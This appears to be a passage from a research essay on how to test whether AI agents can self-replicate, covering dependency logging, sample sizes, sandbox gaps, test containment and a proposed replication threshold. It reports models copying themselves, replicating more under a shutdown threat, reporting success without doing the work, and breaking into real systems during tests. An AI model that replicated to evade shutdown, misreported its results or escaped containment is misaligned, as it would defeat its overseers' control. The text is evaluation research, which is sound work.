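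Biological methods can provide part of the information the test needs. The RAF algorithm identifies which supplies a process needs to keep running and whether it has substitutes for them. A dependency graph shows how long the process could last after people withdrew a supply. An evaluator can use both to list the groups whose refusal could affect the process.

Neither method covers whether those groups would refuse. Maize, for example, can hardly spread its seeds without people because its husks hold the kernels on the cob. If farmers stopped planting it, it would probably disappear within a few years. Yet no government could end maize farming worldwide, because hundreds of millions of people rely on it for food. An AI system that ran hospitals and power grids could be as dependent on its operators as maize is on farmers, and as hard for them to give up.

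Biologists study some cases where one organism withdraws support from another. Soybean plants house bacteria in their roots that supply them with nitrogen, and experiments have found that the plants reduce the oxygen supply to bacteria that stop supplying it. This is quite similar to a cloud company cutting off a harmful customer, except that the plant responds automatically, while the company has to notice the harm, agree on what it means and accept the lost income.

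Evidence about whether the people a process depends on would stop it has to come from contracts, laws, drills and records of how people responded to earlier alerts. A complete list of what OpenAI's agents depended on in June would have had OpenAI at the top, but it would not have shown that the on-call staff would let the test continue.

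## What a better replication test would record

Evaluators can use contracts and drills to learn whether people would stop a process, but they need tests to learn whether it would keep itself going. Results from replication tests look contradictory, partly because evaluators assumed different supplies would be available.

### Why the evidence seems to conflict

In October 2026, Risto Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception and autonomous replication. Their review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rates the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. Three of the authors scored each study on three kinds of validity:

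- **Construct validity:** whether the test measures the property it is meant to measure.
- **Content validity:** whether the test covers all the important parts of that property.
- **External validity:** whether the results would hold outside the test.

The possible scores were "reasonable", "caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided. One "insufficient" score was enough to class a study's evidence as "speculative". Otherwise, the evidence counted as weak if most scores were "caution" and strong if most were "reasonable".

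Only two of the studies covered replication. The review counted the Fudan experiments as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate, and *RepliBench*, a set of component tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), as weak evidence that they can't. Under the review's rules, an even split makes the overall rating "speculative".

That rating depended on one vote. The scoring guide gives testing replication through isolated sub-tasks as an example of "insufficient" content validity. This fairly describes most of RepliBench, but only one of the three raters scored it "insufficient". If a second had agreed, RepliBench would have become "speculative", and the rating for replication would probably have risen to "weakly plausible". The label it received also covers both poor evidence and conflicting evidence, so readers who see only the label can't tell which problem to fix.

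The conflict mostly disappears once we state each test's food set. Agents in 2025 could copy themselves if someone supplied the weights and a machine, as in the Fudan test, but they couldn't reliably obtain weights, money and machines for themselves, which RepliBench also tested.

### What to log

A test should start with a list of everything the process uses and who supplied it, including help during the run. If an overseer overrides a refusal, that is a human input. So is a decision to leave refusals out of the results. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* left them out when it reported nine successes in 47 runs for one Qwen model.

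Evaluators should then check whether each copy can make another. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* defines a replica as a complete, working copy of an agent's weights, code and runtime environment. A copy could meet this definition but be unable to reproduce, in which case it wouldn't be a unit. Crawley and Tanaka count a controller and its internal subagents as one unit. Without that rule, an agent that started 50 subagents would be counted as a population of 51.

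The log should also record each unit's parent, its start time, and when and why it stopped, so that evaluators can work out the number of generations and the takedown rate. The cause of each loss matters because a better harness might prevent crashes but wouldn't stop a cloud company from closing an account. The log should include the full cost of the run and what happened when evaluators withdrew an input.

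Some tests already record parts of this. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on five copying and persistence tasks. It logged the time to the first copy and the use of processors, memory, disk and network. But it limited replication to one copy, and it left out money because buying computing power was too complicated to simulate.

They also combined their measurements into one score, which hides most of what happened. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two of the five tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five, yet both scored 52.76. Claude's score may be a mistake, since the published formula can't give more than about 51 to a model that fails three tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five but scored 7.58, probably because it was slow and went over its resource budgets. The formula also gives little weight to depth, since an endless series of generations would raise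 a task's score by only 29% over a single copy.

| What to record | Tests that already record part of it |
|---|---|
| Outside inputs and their suppliers | Kinniment and colleagues counted overridden refusals; Google DeepMind measured human help in bits |
| Whether each copy can make the next | One RepliBench task; Palisade's chains |
| Number of generations | Palisade's chains; Guan and colleagues' worm |
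| Losses and their causes | *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* imposes losses in one test |
| Full cost | Raizada and colleagues record computing resources but not money |
| Result of withdrawing an input | *Dive into the Agent Matrix* withdraws permission but not supplies |

### How many runs a test needs

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of the five trials that Zhou and Freeman ran. That is an 80% success rate, but the 95% confidence interval is about 28% to 99%. Even if the true rate were 28%, a team would see four or more successes in five trials about one time in 40. Palisade's nine successes in 47 runs give a much narrower interval, about 9% to 33%.

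The uncertainty grows over several generations. If an agent makes one copy at a time, a 90% success rate leaves about a 35% chance of ten unbroken generations (0.9¹⁰). An evaluator who has seen only four successes in five trials could put that chance anywhere from about three in a million to over 90%.

A lineage that branches is much less fragile. If every unit makes two attempts at a 90% success rate and there are enough machines, R is 1.8 and one founder's line has about a 1% chance of dying out. The length of an unbroken chain is therefore a poor guide to whether a lineage would last, so evaluators should estimate R.

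Suppose they want to tell a lineage with an R of 0.8, which should shrink, from one with an R of 1.2, which should grow. They follow each unit from its start until it is lost and count the units it adds. If they accept a 5% chance of each kind of mistake, the number of units they need to follow is about

*n* = (1.645(*σ*₁ + *σ*₂)/0.4)²

where *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the standard deviations of the number of units each unit adds, for an R of 0.8 and of 1.2. The 0.4 is the difference between the two values of R. Under the Poisson model the variance is *R*, and when units differ more it is *R* + *R*²/*k*, with *k* again measuring how evenly units add others.

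The table also shows what running the units would cost if 5% of them were lost each day, so that a unit lasted 20 days on average. The prices come from the discussion of self-funding: about $1 an hour for a cheap model and $6 for a leading one.

| How evenly units add others | Units to follow | Cost at $1 an hour | Cost at $6 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 70 | $34,000 | $200,000 |
| *k* = 1 | 135 | $65,000 | $390,000 |
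| *k* = 0.1 | 740 | $355,000 | $2.1 million |

A large AI company could easily afford any of these tests, but a small nonprofit might afford only the cheapest. The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same and that units succeed or fail independently. Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because one software update could remove every copy on the same kind of machine. Evaluators should therefore spread the units over many founders and, if possible, several separate networks. Using many founders also helps because a single founder's line could easily die out by chance.

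### Withdrawing one input

A removal test can detect complete dependence with few runs. If all five runs with a server continue and all five without it stop, chance alone would produce that split only once in 252 times.

Detecting partial dependence takes more runs. Suppose 80% of lineages continue with an input and 40% continue without it. Evaluators would need just over 20 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Testing twelve inputs would take nearly 300 runs, including one shared comparison group. Testing every pair of inputs, in case one can replace the other, would add about 1,450 more. Using the RAF algorithm to identify likely substitutes, and withdrawing only those together, would take fewer runs.

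To test whether a lineage depends on an input, evaluators should withdraw that input after the lineage has started and wait longer than any stock of it could last. An agent that has paid for its server until the end of the month will look independent of its customers until then. If the input is information, evaluators can scramble the agent's records instead.

The closest existing experiments changed the agents' instructions. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, OpenAI's o4-mini replicated in 90% of runs under the standard instructions but in 20% when forbidden to use more of the cluster's resources. According to the July 2025 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, adding a threat of shutdown raised o4-mini's rate from 20% to 30%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't replicate with or without the threat. The rise for o4-mini is weak evidence, because it was a difference of one run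 if each condition had ten runs, which seems likely given the round percentages.

These experiments measure whether an agent obeys a ban. The resources were still available, so an agent that stopped copying itself might have been able to continue. To measure whether an agent depends on the resources, evaluators would have to make them unavailable.

### What a sandbox leaves out

RepliBench replaces payment companies and cloud providers with simulations where possible. A simulated cloud provider may let a suspicious customer open a tenth account, whereas a real one would investigate. AISI later reported that several replication capabilities were improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments". Evaluators should list each simulated service in the food set. They could also show the logs to fraud staff at a real company and record when those staff would have closed the account.

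Current tests also lack defenders. Even the automated process that shuts down services in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* doesn't search for hidden copies or learn from earlier ones. A better test would use several takedown rates and, in some runs, a security team that tries to remove all copies from the network. This would be expensive, but the team's response times would be useful even if the agents failed.

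Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. AISI saw some models notice that their environment was simulated and then refuse to finish, while others reported success without having done anything. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that such awareness may be more common than it believes. This awareness could make scores too low in a capability test and make a model look better behaved than it is in a propensity test. Evaluators can at least count the runs in which a model mentions being tested and report those results separately.

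If larger groups work together better, tests with small groups are also unlikely to show it unless they are repeated many times. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, doubling a group from 16 agents to 32 raises its success rate from 10% to 12.2%. Detecting that rise with the usual 80% probability would take about 3,300 joint attempts at each size. Comparing 16 agents with 1,024 would take only about 140 attempts at each size, because the predicted difference is larger. But each large-group attempt uses far more agents, so either comparison would take roughly 150,000 agent runs. Only a company that already runs thousands of agents at once could realistically do this.

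#### The danger of running the test

A realistic test can also cause the harm it is meant to measure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident. In all four, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

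Evaluators may want an agent to believe that a test is harmless so that it tries its hardest, but that belief makes a containment failure worse. The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. A replicating agent that escaped in the same way could have spread for seven months. Evaluators should physically isolate the test network, have someone outside the team check the isolation before the first run, and give every copy an expiry date that the agent can't change.

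Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers could ever test the most dangerous properties with high external validity. This seems right for replication, because the only fully realistic test would be releasing the system. Any threshold will therefore depend partly on estimates of how real companies and defenders would respond.

### Component tests or the whole process

Component tests are preferable partly because an agent that only has to rent a simulated server is much less likely to cause harm than one instructed to spread. They are also cheaper, and a failure shows which ability is missing. AISI argues that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate. A developer can use this to argue that a weak model is safe, as long as the agent can't get around the step it failed.

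This argument fails for stronger models because they pass most of the components. Palisade's results show what component tests can miss. One Qwen model gained control of the target machine in 9 of 25 runs but never produced a working copy. With a larger Qwen model, the success rate fell most when the attacking agent handed over to a second agent. Separate component tests could have missed that failure, and a developer might fix it without making the model more capable.

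A sensible compromise is to use component tests for every model and test the whole process only for models that pass most of them. If evaluators log each stage of the full runs, they can still see where a failure happened. They can begin with a few short runs and removal tests, and estimate R only if copies have made further copies. The drawback is that the models that reach this last stage are also the most dangerous to test.

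### A threshold rewritten

Google DeepMind's 2024 replication level is a good one to rewrite, although the company has dropped it, because it already required a model to sustain its copies on rented hardware. It didn't specify for how long, over how many generations or against what resistance. A fuller version could read:

> A model reaches this level if agents built on it can sustain a growing lineage for 90 days on machines they rent. They may use a copy of the model's weights, electricity, the internet, paying customers, and cloud and payment companies that apply their usual checks. People give each founder one instruction and enough money to run for 30 days, then give no further help. A random 5% of units are shut down every day. The lineage must reach at least four generations and pay its full running costs from its own income after day 30. Units that start in the first 30 days must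 each add more than one unit, on average, before they are lost.

The numbers are consistent with one another. If 5% of units were shut down each day, about 99% of the founders would be gone by day 90, so any surviving lineage would consist almost entirely of copies. At least 95% of the units from the first 30 days would also be gone, so the counts of copies they made would be nearly complete. A lineage that only just replaced itself would take about 20 days per generation, so 90 days would allow four generations. Random shutdowns make a *k* of 1 reasonable, so evaluators would need to follow about 135 units. Seventy founders should provide that many within 30 days if R is at least 0.8.

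Nobody should run this as a live test. Evaluators would have to simulate the customers and companies and estimate how much the simulation affects the result. A developer should act before a model meets the whole condition, perhaps when R reaches 0.8, since the estimate could be wrong and the next model will probably be more capable.

The 5% removal rate is the weakest number in the test. Owners removed Conficker far more slowly than that, while a cloud company that recognised a rogue customer could close all of that customer's accounts in a day. Evaluators should repeat the test at perhaps 1% and 20% and publish the highest removal rate at which the lineage still grows.

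This version would still miss Guan and colleagues' worm, which never rented anything. To test an agent like that, a developer would need a second version that replaces the customers and companies in the food set with vulnerable machines and does not require the agent to earn money.
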